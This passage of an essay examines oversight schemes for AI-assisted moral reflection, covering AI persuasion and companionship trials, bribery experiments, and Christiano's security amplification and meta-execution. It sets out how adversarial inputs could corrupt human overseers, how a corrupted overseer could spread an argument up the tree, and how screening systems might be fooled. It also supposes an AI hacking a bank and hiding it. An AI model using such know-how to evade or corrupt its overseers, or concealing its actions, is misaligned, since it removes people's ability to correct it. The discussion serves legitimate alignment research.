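If short conversations add up, people who talk with an AI system every day should change in ways that people who talk with it once do not. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned one to each participant in two trials. In one, 2,028 adults in the UK talked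 with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

After the month of conversations, belief that AI systems really are conscious was 4.9 points higher among people who had talked with a warm version than among those who had talked with a cold one. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The warm versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points after the month and by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points after one conversation. Whether AI systems are conscious is a matter of belief, but a deliberator asked about Dai's game would rely on a similar belief.

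These results suggest that some effects need repetition. Each trial assigned versions at random, so the differences between the warm and cold versions are good evidence of cause and effect. But the researchers didn't randomise who had one conversation and who had twenty. The people who had one conversation also answered a month later, while the others answered just after their last one. Given how much persuasion fades in a month, the single conversation may have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it.

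Some effects shrank with repeated exposure, while others grew. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth this advantage had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, people became sadder about the conversations ending, by about 2 points a week across all versions. At the end, 44 per cent of them spent extra time saying goodbye to the model. When the danger is greatest therefore depends on the kind of influence.

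Two other trials looked mainly at people's social lives. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type to the chatbot or talk with one of its two voices, and to discuss a certain kind of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and saw less of other people. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and people who are becoming lonelier may well use it more. The differences caused by random assignment were small. For example, after adjusting for time spent, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything.

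Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so we can't tell from it how four weeks without one would have affected them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games. Participants did one or the other for at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, but the chatbot group reported more desire to connect with others after one week and after two.

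Participants in all of these trials spent little total time in conversation. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged about 5.3 minutes a day, or two and a half hours over the four weeks. If a session lasts an eight-hour day, as the sessions in cousin_it's tree might, a deliberator could talk with an adviser for longer in one session than these people did in a month. But she would not have the nights between conversations, when people can grow attached to something or lose interest in it, and nobody knows how much that matters.

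The evidence on longer conversations is only observational. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used versions of the company's AI model, Claude, to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for the potential to distort value judgments, which they defined as a user handing over moral judgments to the AI. For example, a user might repeatedly ask whether she or her partner is in the right and accept each verdict without thinking it through. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

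The researchers found no conversation that had demonstrably led someone to judge against her own values. They found signs of actual distortion in users' beliefs about reality in about one conversation in 2,000. But their method could detect distorted value judgments only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted would probably see nothing to report. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. Asking deliberators whether they were happy with a session would therefore not reveal the problem either.

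The summaries of severe cases describe conversations of 15 to more than 200 exchanges, compared with about six in the persuasion trials. The length may cause the harm, or people who want somebody else to decide for them may simply talk longer. Changes within a conversation are more informative. False beliefs, such as the conviction that neighbours and the police are running a joint surveillance operation, mostly became more extreme as the conversation went on, whereas people mostly handed over moral judgment to about the same degree throughout. A time limit would therefore cut short a growing delusion, but it would do less for a deliberator who is ready from the start to let an adviser decide.

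### Influence that needs a continuing partner

Some influence works only if two people expect to deal with each other again. Bribery is an example, since neither side can take the other to court. A firm that pays an official has to trust her to return the favour, and she has more reason to do so if she hopes for another payment. Some governments therefore move officials between posts regularly. Abbink tested this idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and later in the journal article *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

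The participants, mostly students in Bonn, played 30 rounds of a game for money. In each round, one player, the "firm", could send up to 9 units of play money to another, the "official". If she accepted, she received three times the amount, but there was a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose everything they had earned. She then chose between two options. The honest one gave each of them 36 units. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 units from each of the 16 other people in the room. Returning the favour therefore cost the official 6 units, and her only selfish reason to do it was the hope of another bribe later.

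In Abbink's experiment, 54 people played with a randomly chosen partner in each round. He compared them with 36 people from an earlier experiment who kept the same partner for all 30 rounds. The average bribe was 1.65 units with changing partners and 2.93 with fixed partners. Officials chose the harmful option in 14.3 per cent of rounds with changing partners, compared with 43.3 per cent with fixed partners. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, but the rules and software were otherwise the same.

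Later experiments had similar results. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019) found that rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of the bribes they were offered and made fewer harmful decisions because of bribes. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that officials in both countries returned the favour less often when dealing with strangers.

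Accepting a bribe doesn't require a change in values. An official can take money for years and still think it is wrong. If rotation stops her, it is because she has less to gain, not because she has become more honest. The players in Abbink's game never spoke to each other, and their instructions did not mention bribery. His experiment supports the modest claim that people have less influence over each other when they don't expect to meet again. A teacher or friend who changes someone's values over many years probably also needs the relationship to last, but nothing in the game resembles admiration or friendship.

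Rotation did not remove the influence completely, either. In one round out of seven, the official still chose the harmful option, although she could not know whether she would meet the same partner again. Some people seem to return a stranger's favour even when doing so leaves them and everyone else worse off. A deliberator might likewise do a favour for an adviser who has been kind to her for ten minutes.

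A relationship also lets a persuader learn about the person he is trying to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding the original view, but this added less than half a point on average. The models had only a short profile, though, and someone who has known a deliberator for a year might do much more with what he knows.

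### What a short session would block

If each deliberator takes part only once, for fifteen minutes, nobody can build a lasting relationship with her inside the process, and no influence can accumulate over weeks. The evidence supports the proposal on both points, although it concerns bribes, loneliness and attachment to chatbots more than values. Most of this protection comes from each session starting fresh, rather than from its length. A person who came back for fifteen minutes every day and remembered everything would spend more time with an adviser than most participants in the month-long trials did.

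The fresh start erases only the deliberator's memory, so an AI adviser could still learn from one session to the next. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions most, then used it to choose among a dozen or more possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasiveness of freely available models by 2.3 points and of leading commercial ones by about 0.6. Splitting a moral question into 80,000 sessions would produce more conversations than the model was trained on. If an adviser took part in those sessions and its operator could see the answers, the adviser would have more practice at persuasion with each new deliberator.

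A single fifteen-minute conversation is long enough to produce all the effects that the persuasion trials measured, and a written message can have much of the same effect in one minute. Sessions short enough to prevent persuasion would be too short for the deliberators to think well.

Deliberators may be harder to persuade than the people in these trials, who were members of the public in paid online studies, with little at stake and no training in resisting persuasion. Knowledge may help a bit. In the trials of 2026, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But none of the studies described here tests skilled, well-briefed deliberators against a superhuman persuader, so we can only guess how much harder they would be to persuade. The time limit would also make their skill harder to use. The AI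 made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, which leaves about 23 seconds to check each one.

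## How does narrowing what each person sees make an attack harder?

A written message can change someone's mind in about a minute, so a time limit gives little protection against an argument that a deliberator reads from start to finish. To prevent anyone from reading a whole argument, Christiano proposed that the group split every question into pieces too small to contain an attack, then build an answer from what people say about the pieces.

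He measured security by how hard it is to find an input on which someone behaves badly, rather than by the number of such inputs, because an input that nobody can find does no harm. Security amplification combines deliberators into a group that is harder to attack, and each round has to multiply the difficulty. Suppose the easiest attack on one person takes a million attempts to find. Six rounds that each make attacks ten times harder to find would raise that to a trillion, while six rounds that each add a million attempts would raise it only to seven million, which would hardly slow down an attacker with a computer.

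The process also needs people who are fairly secure to begin with, because no way of arranging them helps if ordinary inputs often make them fail. In 2016 Christiano thought people were secure enough, since other people can't reliably exploit them. The persuasion trials of 2025 and 2026 make this less certain now that AI systems can do the persuading, although changing someone's view of a government policy is very different from turning them into a saboteur.

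### One sentence, many readers

In Christiano's meta-execution, each deliberator receives a message made up of text and pointers to things she hasn't read. She can open a pointer, pass it on unopened, ask another deliberator a question, or finish by writing a reply.

Dai asked him to show how this would work on a single sentence, which Dai had chosen because it is slightly ambiguous. It says that "some of the undisciplined children in his class" had a problem, namely that they "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's answer went roughly like this:

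1. The deliberator at the top receives a question about the meaning of the sentence with the list of words [X]. She doesn't open [X], so she knows only that there is a sentence.
2. She considers each way of cutting the list in two. For each cut, she asks what the first part might mean, what the second part might mean, and how plausible each meaning is.
3. For the cut after "class", one reply describes a noun phrase that refers to [y] and implies [x]. Another describes a verb phrase that implies [z] and attributes [w] to whatever the noun refers to.
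4. She asks which meanings fit together. The best combination is that [w] is true of [y], and that [x] and [z] hold as well.
5. Other deliberators check how plausible this is, for example by working out what would follow from it or how else someone might have expressed it.

The group now has a meaning it can work with, but the woman at the top doesn't know the sentence is about children. The ambiguity caused more trouble. Christiano thought the group might have to search a large database for similar sentences to find the other reading. A group that splits up its work also loses other abilities that its members have as individuals.

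The proposal assumes that the deliberators are software. Before one of them reads a message, the system saves a copy of her, and later questions can go to that copy. Each deliberator also has a budget. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one unit, and she must give part of her budget to anyone she asks for help. When her budget runs out, she must reply at once, so the chain of questions can't continue forever.

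Meta-execution also adds a step that HCH doesn't have. The opening message asks what an agent should do after receiving a certain input, but contains only a pointer to that input. A reader named Donovan asked whether this extra step is the main source of security, while the splitting mainly makes the group more capable. That reading seems reasonable, because in HCH the top Hugh reads the whole question before he splits it, and if the question is an attack, it does its damage before he asks anyone for help.

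### When is a piece simpler than the whole?

The argument that splitting questions makes people safer depends on ranking questions by complexity. Let $k_0$ be the level below which questions are too simple to split, and let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. Christiano hoped that $k_0$ is lower than $k_A$. If so, a group that receives a question as complex as $k_A$ can keep splitting it until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack, and therefore safe. Any attack that works on the group must be more complex than the simplest one that works on an individual. He planned to build a group out of such groups, and so on, until no attacker could find an attack complex enough to work.

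This requires every question above $k_0$ to split into strictly simpler pieces and every question below it to be safe. It also requires a group of cooperative members to be cooperative as a whole, which Christiano considered an open problem.

To define complexity, he imagined that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He can use any method that isn't actively malicious. Sometimes he types random characters, and sometimes he thinks of an event in his life and asks about that. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that he ends up with the question $Q$, its complexity is

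$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the question is half as likely. A question he would pick one time in 1,000 has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one he would pick one time in a million has about 20. Complexity in this sense is unrelated to difficulty, so "Is it wrong to lie?" is simple, while a string of twelve random letters is very complex even though it doesn't ask anything. An attack is likely to be complex because a well-meaning person is very unlikely to hit on it by accident.

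Half of the time, Christiano chooses his question by picking a random question and then picking one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. This makes a subquestion more likely to be chosen if it comes up in answering many different questions. For example, someone might ask when an event happened to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

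Suppose that every question has $N$ subquestions, and that $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ are all the questions that lead to the subquestion $S$. Christiano uses this method half of the time, picks one of the parents with probability $\sum \mu(Q_i)$, and then picks $S$ from its $N$ subquestions with probability $1/N$. His other methods can only make $S$ more likely, so

$$\mu(S) \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

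$S$ is simpler than its parent $Q$ if $\mu(S)$ is greater than $\mu(Q)$. This is certain to be the case when

$$\frac{\mu(Q)}{\sum_i \mu(Q_i)} < \frac{1}{2N}$$

The left side is the probability that $Q$ is the parent, for someone who has seen only $S$. A subquestion is therefore simpler than its parent if it gives people less than a 1 in $2N$ chance of guessing the parent correctly. With sixteen subquestions, the threshold is 1 in 32. Since 32 is $2^5$, each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. Four of these bits come from the sixteen subquestions, and the fifth comes from Christiano using this method only half the time.

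Suppose each parent has a probability of one in a billion, or a complexity of about 30 bits. If 100 such parents lead to the same subquestion, its probability is at least $100/32$, or about three, in a billion. Its complexity is then at most 28.3 bits, so it is simpler than any of its parents. If only ten parents lead to it, the formula guarantees only that its probability is at least 0.3 in a billion and its complexity at most 31.6 bits, so it may be more complex than its parents.

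For Dai's puzzle about the game, this means that the subquestions have to be generic. Whether a process has ended if nobody ever resumes it could be a subquestion of a problem about games, data archives or patients in a coma. But a subquestion about a player whose game has accidentally evolved creatures probably comes from Dai's puzzle, and asking it makes nothing simpler. Splitting a question into more subquestions makes the condition stricter. With 64 subquestions, each has to discard seven bits.

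A large reduction in complexity also takes a lot of people. To get from 100 bits to 27 in eight rounds, each round has to remove about nine bits, so each subquestion must have about 16,000 equally likely parent questions. Splitting into sixteen for eight rounds produces 4.3 billion pieces, although many might be the same few questions, and the group could reuse the answers. The 80,000 sessions that could replace ten years of one person's thought are enough for about four rounds. This matters less in AI training, because distillation produces a fast system that answers whole branches of the tree at once.

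Christiano thought the real situation was better than the formula suggests. The questions that reach the group vary at random, which makes the parent harder to guess, and a very simple subquestion may be likely for other reasons. But he was sure this wasn't the right definition of complexity. He expected a better one to require splitting questions so that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of possible parents. He invited others to work on the problem and expected to return to it himself.

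### How small is small enough?

Christiano estimated how complex a question could get before it became dangerous to a careful overseer. He had in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who knows about every problem anyone has thought of. He felt fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ queries (about 27 bits) would not contain an attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where in between the attacks would begin, and both figures are intuitions.

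*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* translates them into what a person could see at one time:

| What the deliberator sees | With $10^8$ possible inputs | With $10^{30}$ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

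A given number of bits holds more words of typical English because English is so predictable. Each word adds only about 2.6 bits on average, compared with 13 for a random word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

By this standard, most of the sessions described so far show people too much. The question "If someone saves a process and never resumes it, has the process ended?" has thirteen words, or about 34 bits if it is typical English, just above the level at which Christiano felt safe. The deliberator who compares six answers sees far more. The 200-word messages that changed people's political views in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues contain more than 500 bits, about five times the level that worried Christiano.

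The same analysis calls oversight high-bandwidth when a person can read whatever she likes until her time runs out, and low-bandwidth when she can see only inputs from a small, fixed set. The low-bandwidth limit applies to the replies she receives as well as to the original question. A fifteen-minute session with no limit on what she can read is therefore high-bandwidth.

The distinction between high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight matters for judging how much support the proposal has. High-bandwidth oversight is easy to picture and resembles how people already work together, but Christiano was mainly confident in the low-bandwidth version. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* warns that readers may combine the plausibility of the high-bandwidth version with Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth one, and end up too optimistic about both.

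If the set of possible inputs is small enough, the system doesn't need a person while it is running. An operator could show her every input in advance, record her responses, and use the resulting lookup table in her place. Anyone who doubts that enough copies of such a table could solve a problem should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could solve it. At 30 seconds per input, a table for $10^8$ inputs would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, or 400 people one year, but a table for $10^{30}$ inputs would be impossible to build.

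A table would be good for security because people could inspect it before anyone relied on it. It's much less obvious that a table could do moral philosophy, because each entry would contain only a reaction to a few words. Somebody would have to work out beforehand how to combine millions of these reactions into a considered judgment.

### How one corrupted person corrupts others

A narrow view also limits what people can do to each other. Suppose one of the billion Hughs at the bottom of cousin_it's tree reads a clever argument for sabotage and accepts it. If he can write whatever he likes, he can repeat the argument in his answer. The Hugh above him reads it, and because he is the same man, it works on him too. The argument needs only nine messages to reach the top. Every Hugh who accepts it along the way can also spread it down other branches by putting it in questions he hasn't sent yet.

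It makes no difference how the first Hugh became corrupted. An attacker may have planted the argument in the original question, or Hugh may have thought of it himself on a bad day.

If messages have to come from a small, safe set, a corrupted Hugh can't send the argument that corrupted him. He can hide it behind a pointer, but anyone who opens the pointer sees only a small piece. He can still send a wrong answer, but a vote among several Hughs can correct it as long as the others haven't gone wrong in the same way. The narrow view makes voting more useful because it stops one failure from causing the next.

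But this works only if every message in the set is safe. If one message in 100 million were dangerous, an honest deliberator would hardly ever come across it, but a corrupted one who knew about it would send it on purpose.

### Looking for attacks in advance

Christiano proposed searching for attacks before relying on the system. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need fifty years to produce 100 million.

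He still considered the test easy, for two reasons. First, a person can write many queries at once, for example by describing a whole family of questions, and people would have to try out only the ones that look like attacks. Second, he suspected that people looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as people picking queries at random. Whether the test is practical depends largely on this guess, since a factor of ten would cut the fifty years to five, and a factor of a thousand would cut them to about eighteen days.

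If 100 million random queries contain no attack, attacks probably make up fewer than about three in 100 million of the queries that people draw at random. The test could still miss some attacks, and an attacker needs only one. A query that comes up on average once in 100 million draws has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the test. The searchers would need around two billion draws before they could expect to have seen every query that is at least this common.

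Dai had raised a more basic objection in an earlier exchange about searching for weaknesses. A team of searchers may miss kinds of attack that an AI system with different abilities could find. Some failures may also be too subtle for any person to recognise, even when the searchers see them. Christiano replied that he had nothing close to a solution but saw a plausible approach.

Recognising an attack would be especially hard in moral reflection. Other people can see the damage if an overseer starts to sabotage a computer network, but when a deliberator reads ten words and gives an unusual answer to a moral question, it may be unclear whether the words misled her or she saw something that everyone else missed. Christiano's estimate was also for one careful, well-briefed person, while a reflection with 80,000 participants would include some who are much easier to mislead. A set of inputs that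 is safe for that person may not be safe for all of them.

### Three attacks that might get through

Christiano tried the idea on three hypothetical weaknesses. He said he couldn't argue convincingly that meta-execution would fix any of them, only that it plausibly might.

Suppose a deliberator fails whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows this, so nobody can block the phrase. In meta-execution, one person sees "not", another sees "playing" and a third sees "solitaire", and each answers questions about that one word. Someone higher up learns only that the sentence containing these words denies that a certain person is doing a certain activity. The group can understand the sentence without anyone reading the phrase.

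The phrase could still come up by accident, because the deliberators have to put their own messages into words. Christiano suggested that they vary their wording at random. If the phrase has three parts and there are five equally good ways to express each, the exact combination comes up only once in 125 attempts. An attacker can no longer just send the phrase and has to create a situation in which the group is likely to produce it despite the random wording. A vote can deal with the rare accidents that remain. None of this helps if the dangerous phrase is as common as "one more", but a deliberator vulnerable to such a common phrase wasn't secure enough to begin with.

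One group can split a long message into sentences, and its members can themselves be groups that split those sentences into words. This should be less slow than it sounds, because no single group has to take the whole message apart word by word.

Splitting up words doesn't help with an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because somebody eventually has to judge whether the argument works. Christiano proposed judging it in the abstract. One deliberator decides how to find out whether a conclusion [x] follows from the premises [a] and [b], without opening any of the three. Others carry out the steps. Somebody then looks at the list of steps and asks whether it was right to be convinced by them. He thought people could probably find abstract methods more accurate than trusting their first impression, but that only experiments could settle this.

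If a bad argument gets through this process, either one of the steps may have been misleading, in which case the group can split it further, or the list of steps as a whole may have been. The second possibility worried him more, because it might repeat at every level. The argument might convince people, and so might a description of how it convinced them, and then a description of how they assessed that description. He called this a fixed point. If such an argument exists, further rounds of security amplification don't help, because an attacker only has to find that one argument.

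Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also wasn't sure that such an argument would count as an attack, since it seems to convince people for reasons they endorse. His uncertainty is reasonable if endorsement is the standard. But Dai's objection to that standard applies here too, and security amplification cannot detect a mistake that people endorse at every step.

An argument made of small steps comes fairly close to an example of an attack that works because each person sees only one part. Suppose one deliberator considers whether it is harmless to end a mind that has existed for a tenth of a second, and says yes. Thousands of others each consider whether another tenth of a second could make the difference, and say no. Someone who checks the logic without seeing the content confirms that each step follows from the one before. The group concludes that it is harmless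 to end a mind of any age. A person who saw the beginning and the end together would notice the error at once, but nobody in this arrangement sees both. Philosophers have known this kind of argument since antiquity, so a deliberator who recognises the pattern could raise the alarm, but this protects the group only against patterns its members already know.

Christiano's last example was a faulty intuition. Some questions produce an immediate reaction that a person can't explain or break down. If she thinks about simulated minds and torture, for instance, she may panic and give an irrational answer. An attacker could design an argument that depends entirely on that one reaction.

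Here the group can compensate for a possible weakness in the person's judgment. It can ask about many versions of the case, with details changed at random, and look at the overall pattern of answers. It can look for reasons why this kind of intuition might be unreliable. It can also treat a strong reaction as evidence without letting it settle the matter. Christiano saw no grounds for calling a reaction a weakness if it survives these checks.

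Changing a question's details helps when the problem lies in those details, but much less with questions such as whether it is all right to delete one of two identical minds. If Dai was right to distrust people's intuitions about this, their answers will be unreliable however the question is varied. Moral reflection depends on such intuitions more than AI training does, because it has few other kinds of evidence.

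### What became of the idea

Christiano thought people could test much of this without waiting for better AI. Volunteers could assess arguments both abstractly and directly, and researchers could compare the results. Or researchers could pick a simple idea and test whether a group can make good decisions without any member seeing it, even if someone is trying to sneak it in. He experimented with meta-execution in the summer of 2016 as part of a programming project. The experiments made him much more optimistic about the claims, but he wasn't sure the method was practical.

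Christiano later added a note to his original post, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was now clear to him that meta-execution can't work on its own. He didn't explain why in the note. His 2018 essay suggests one possible reason, which is that a group can go wrong even if all its members are sensible and cooperative, and narrowing what each member sees doesn't prevent this. A critic had made a related point in a contest Christiano ran for objections to his approach. Meta-execution is flexible enough to run any computer program, so an attacker could send an input that makes the group carry out the attacker's program step by step while nobody sees anything alarming. A narrow view might even help the attacker, because nobody sees enough to become suspicious.

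The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised another doubt, telling Dai that a low-bandwidth overseer would be nice if it worked but seemed unlikely to be competitive, meaning as capable as AI systems that developers train without such limits. Dai remembered Christiano being evenly split between the low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth versions. This objection is weaker for moral reflection. A company that trains a slow and clumsy system may lose customers to a rival, but if humanity really has agreed to wait before taking irreversible steps, it can use a slow method, as long as that method can reach good answers.

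Hubinger thought filtering would probably be a better way to deal with strange inputs. In filtered HCH, the deliberators can read longer messages, but something screens them first. This keeps much of the ability that a narrow view gives up, but the screening has to be secure too. A person who screens messages has to read any dangerous arguments in them, while a program avoids that risk but may miss new kinds of attack. In a later discussion of overseeing advanced AI, a sceptic made a similar complaint about cheap screening systems that catch nearly everything suspicious along with much that is harmless. He expected that sufficiently capable AI systems would fool them too easily. False alarms would be a particular problem in moral reflection, because an argument that could correct a widespread moral error is likely to look strange at first.

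Another option may be to leave the overseers vulnerable to attack and make the trained system safe by other means. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Christiano thought that methods for improving an AI system's worst-case behaviour might achieve this even with high-bandwidth oversight. In a similar plan of Hubinger's, an amplified overseer would repeatedly inspect the system's internals during training to check that it wasn't deceiving anyone.

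Research on narrowing what each person sees seems to have largely stopped. Years after Christiano's posts, a reader asked why hardly anyone talked about security amplification or meta-execution any more. He had searched the forum where much of this discussion took place and found only one passing mention in three years. The one person who answered didn't know, but compared the approach to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents and saw no reason why it would behave well.

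Christiano had moved on to other work. Filan (2021) introduced him in a podcast interview as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) who had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team. ARC has more recently described ways to estimate a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure. Its guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour will resemble observed behaviour. That rule is also a good reason to be careful about searching through 100 million queries and trusting the rest.

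The newer methods rely on studying a neural network's internals, so they don't work for human deliberators. Nobody can inspect a person's mind in that way to find out which ten words would corrupt her.

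## What kinds of reflection cannot be done in short, narrow sessions?

People who translate French well often can't explain how they do it. They have read thousands of French sentences alongside English versions, and they can use what they learned only when they see a whole sentence in context. Dai used translation to show what a group loses when each member sees only a small part of a problem. If one deliberator gets the first three words of a sentence, another gets the next three, and nobody reads the whole sentence, the group can't use most of what its members know about French.

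Christiano granted this but proposed splitting tasks anyway, even though the translations would be worse. He thought that after enough rounds of splitting, the group might know no French at all and have nothing better to suggest than a dictionary. He wrote that the method replaces the original person with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. Moral thought may suffer similarly, because people are often better at judging a situation than at explaining how they judged it.

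### Understanding a request and judging what helps

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai extended the example to corrigibility. Christiano's overseers have to be corrigible, meaning that they try to help the person they serve and to keep that person informed and in control. Dai observed that when he tries to help someone in this way, he builds a picture of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what they mean. Then he looks for a course of action that balances the request against the person's morals and values and, above all, leaves them in control. He couldn't explain in any detail how he does this, so he suspected that the skill works only on a whole request from someone he knows something about.

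Suppose a woman asks an assistant to "deal with" the letters her late mother left. A family friend would guess that she can't bear to read them yet and would put them somewhere safe. In a group that splits up the request, one deliberator explains what people usually mean by "dealing with" papers, another lists ways of disposing of paper, and a third says whether old letters are worth money. All three could answer sensibly and the group might still shred the letters. Dai also pointed out that people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so the group might not realize it should ask the woman what she meant.

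Christiano would probably expect the group to notice that shredding is irreversible and to check first. In the same discussion he argued that recognizing a momentous decision takes little sophistication, even if making it well takes a lot.

Another participant described a man who went on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and read from them when he was stuck. A friend could easily tell him to stop, but would find it much harder to explain exactly what is wrong with it, so that he also avoids all the similar mistakes he hasn't made yet. Christiano agreed that people have a lot of unspoken knowledge of this kind, but he didn't think an AI system needs to share it to be safe.

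Dai then asked whether the group could learn the missing skills from people outside it. If those people look at large pieces, the pieces may corrupt them, and the group will learn from corrupted people. But "in small chunks, you won't get all the information that you need". Learning from the overseer has the same problem. Dai concluded that he could not see a safe way to learn corrigibility.

The dilemma holds only if no piece can be both big enough and safe. A piece big enough to hold a single sentence may be safe, although twenty words is already in the range where Christiano wasn't sure. But a fair account of a family quarrel takes several pages, and the case for a moral theory takes a book.

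Christiano mainly objected to how Dai used the word "corrigible". Dai took it to require about as much understanding of people as a typical human has, whereas Christiano meant only that a system helps as well as it can. Suppose a man asks his AI system to make him money, and it hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that this is against his morals. Christiano regarded this as incompetence. In his sense, the system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack so that the man couldn't correct it. Dai later added a note to his post saying that he had used the word differently.

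This defence is much weaker for moral reflection. An assistant that understands its user's values poorly can ask him about them and accept correction. But the only task of moral reflection is to understand values, so it fails if that understanding is poor, and there is no user who knows better and can correct it.

### Years of study in sessions of a day

Some knowledge takes longer than one session to acquire. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) imagined copies of a clever person who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy lives for one day and can get as far as understanding algebra in that time. He asked how such copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses how the slope of the error changes without writing out the full table of second derivatives.

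He chose Hessian-free optimization because no everyday comparison conveys it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he didn't think that picture would let anyone design something with the method. Even if a good enough comparison existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it. He therefore suspected that the copies would end up like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer by hand, which wouldn't understand any of the brilliant things the computer might do.

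Christiano accepted that splitting up work can't do better than letting one person think for as long as she likes. But he expected that people with only a short time each would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he wanted to settle the disagreement by experiment. In another exchange he argued that anything people can formalise can be spread across many people, because each can apply the rules to a small part. On this view, intuition only gets a mathematician more quickly to conclusions that following the rules would have led to anyway.

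This answer works fairly well for calculus, since plenty of students differentiate correctly without knowing why the rules work. But people have formalised very little of morality, and new moral ideas often start as a vague sense that several things belong together. In the 1970s, women in the United States compared their experiences at work and found that they shared a problem they had no name for, which came to be called "sexual harassment". Anyone can now explain the idea in a minute, but a deliberator who had only fifteen minutes and one of the original incidents to consider back then would probably have seen a rude boss and a woman who was unlucky in her job.

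Passing on a moral concept can therefore be much quicker than forming it. People in short sessions might work well enough with the concepts they already have but rarely form new ones. Longer sessions would help. One participant in the exchange about formal rules guessed that a scientist with a week could absorb her predecessors' results in a day or two and then add to them, but that thirty minutes would be far too short. Another worried that the reading alone might take the scientist's whole week.

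### Finding an idea and checking it

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results in his short life, many of which came to him in sudden flashes. He once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of a certain house have the same sum as those to its right. Which house is it, and how many houses are on the street?

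The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Two deliberators can check this in a few minutes, one adding the numbers from 1 to 203 and the other adding those from 205 to 288. Both get 20,706. A group could also have found the answer by brute force, with about 450 people each trying one length of street. But Ramanujan gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solves all problems of this kind. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

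Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) asks whether HCH could match a theorem-proving program that reasoned as Ramanujan did. This matters because Christiano wants the group to be better informed than the system it oversees, so that the system can't hide anything from it. Zhu thought explicit reasoning in words could check Ramanujan's results, most of which later mathematicians have confirmed, but he saw no reason to believe it could have produced them.

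One reader of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* replied that HCH could take the program apart, work out why its methods succeed and reason the same way, but warned that this could take vastly more work than running the program. Another reader doubted that Ramanujan's mind was so unusual, and argued that anyone who can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate him too. That may be true, but nobody has shown that people in short sessions can imitate today's best mathematicians.

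In mathematics, a group that can't find an idea can still recognise a good one when an outsider supplies it, but this may not be true in ethics. Suppose an outsider proposes that an animal's pain matters as much as a person's equally intense pain. The group can check whether the arguments for this are valid, but it can't do a calculation to confirm that the idea is right.

### Weighing many judgments together

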